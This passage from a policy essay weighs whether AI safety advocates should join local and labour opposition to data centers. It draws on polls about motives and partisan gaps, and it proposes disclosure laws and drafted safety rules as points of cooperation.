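Most opponents of data centers don't mention AI when asked for their reasons. Half of the opponents Gallup surveyed cited resources such as water and energy, 22% cited quality of life and about a fifth cited costs, according to Semafor. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI. The range is wide because Gallup counted general dislike of AI and specific worries about it separately, and the same person could have expressed both. Masley admits that this conclusion is convenient for someone who writes about data center misconceptions.

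The timing supports Masley too. Heatmap, a climate news site, found voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center nearby. By May 2026, 71% were opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). General concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and mid-2026, so it can't explain this rise by itself.

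Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) instead treats local fights as a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. Most opponents can't be reacting to noise they have heard, since only 8% of Americans are sure that they live near a data center, according to Fortune (2026). Pew Research Center also found that living near one has little effect on people's views, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). But these findings could also fit Masley's explanation, that people are reacting to years of news stories about water and electricity. A poll Masley cites is better evidence for Brookings. It found that AI data centers were less popular than traditional ones, though AI sites are also larger, which could explain some of the difference. Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition without being its main cause.

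Safety advocates could still find support among people with other motives. If 70% of Americans oppose a local data center and 80% want guardrails on AI, which is close to recent poll results, then at least 50% hold both views. That is at least 71% of the data center opponents. But wanting guardrails is a weak commitment, and few voters rank AI among their top issues.

### Whether the issue would become partisan

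Republicans and Democrats agree more about regulating AI than about how dangerous it is:

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Oppose a local data center (Gallup) | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Keep existing AI security rules (cited by the Economic Policy Institute) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Want guardrails on AI (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
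| Want new AI regulations (cited by the Economic Policy Institute) | 63% | 59% | 4 points |

The Gallup figures come from The Verge Today (2026), and the AI Policy Institute figures come from Transformer. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and "very serious" is a stronger answer than "oppose".

Opposition to data centers divides the parties more than support for AI rules does, so safety advocates could lose some Republican support by linking the two. But the parties are even further apart on whether AI is very dangerous, which is the advocates' central claim, so avoiding data centers would not keep AI safety out of party politics. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that rising living costs help hold together the left-right alliance against data centers, but experts warned that the alliance could weaken.

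Safety advocates and the left have already backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by Brad Carson of Public First backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on extinction had been "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

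### Cooperating without merging

Safety advocates could work with other groups on particular bills and stay out of the rest of their campaigns. Leicht prefers organizations that speak for a specific group, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Similarly, in 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The endorsement didn't require the union to adopt the whole safety agenda or safety groups to take a position on actors' contracts.

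Disclosure is a promising shared demand. Humans First complains that companies use shell companies and secrecy agreements to hide their plans from residents. A law could require developers to reveal who will use a site, how much compute it will hold, and how much water and power it will consume. Residents would learn what was coming, and safety advocates would know where companies could train the largest models. Construction unions would have less reason to oppose disclosure than a moratorium, because disclosure doesn't stop a project.

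Advocates could also draft safety rules for lawmakers to add to data center bills, without campaigning for the bills. For example, they could write limits on how companies use AI internally, which the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill lacks. Staying out of the campaigns would keep safety groups away from doubtful claims about water. Humans First's experience suggests that these groups should publish their drafts and disclose their funding, since critics are likely to look for hidden ties.

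### Which facts should decide it

Masley would reconsider if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls. The case for joining local and labor opponents therefore depends partly on whether Congress could pass such a moratorium. State moratoriums offer much less, because most of the blocked projects can move elsewhere.

Votes in 2027 will provide evidence on whether moratoriums replace rules for models. Masley's worry about politicians taking easy credit would look less serious if legislators who vote to halt data centers also support safety bills, and right if they lose interest in AI afterwards. Allies who give up the safety provisions first when negotiating bills would confirm Leicht's warning.

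Pollsters could test the risk of polarization. They could describe the same safety bill to two random groups of Republicans and tell only one group that data center opponents support it. If that group supported the bill much less, safety advocates would have a strong reason to stay apart from those opponents. Pollsters could also ask data center opponents whether they would still support limits on AI models if the local project moved away. No published poll seems to include this question.

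The answer also depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. An advocate who expects it within two or three years may accept unreliable allies because there is little time to build a better coalition. One who expects it in twenty years has more reason to protect safety advocates' credibility, which they would need throughout that period.
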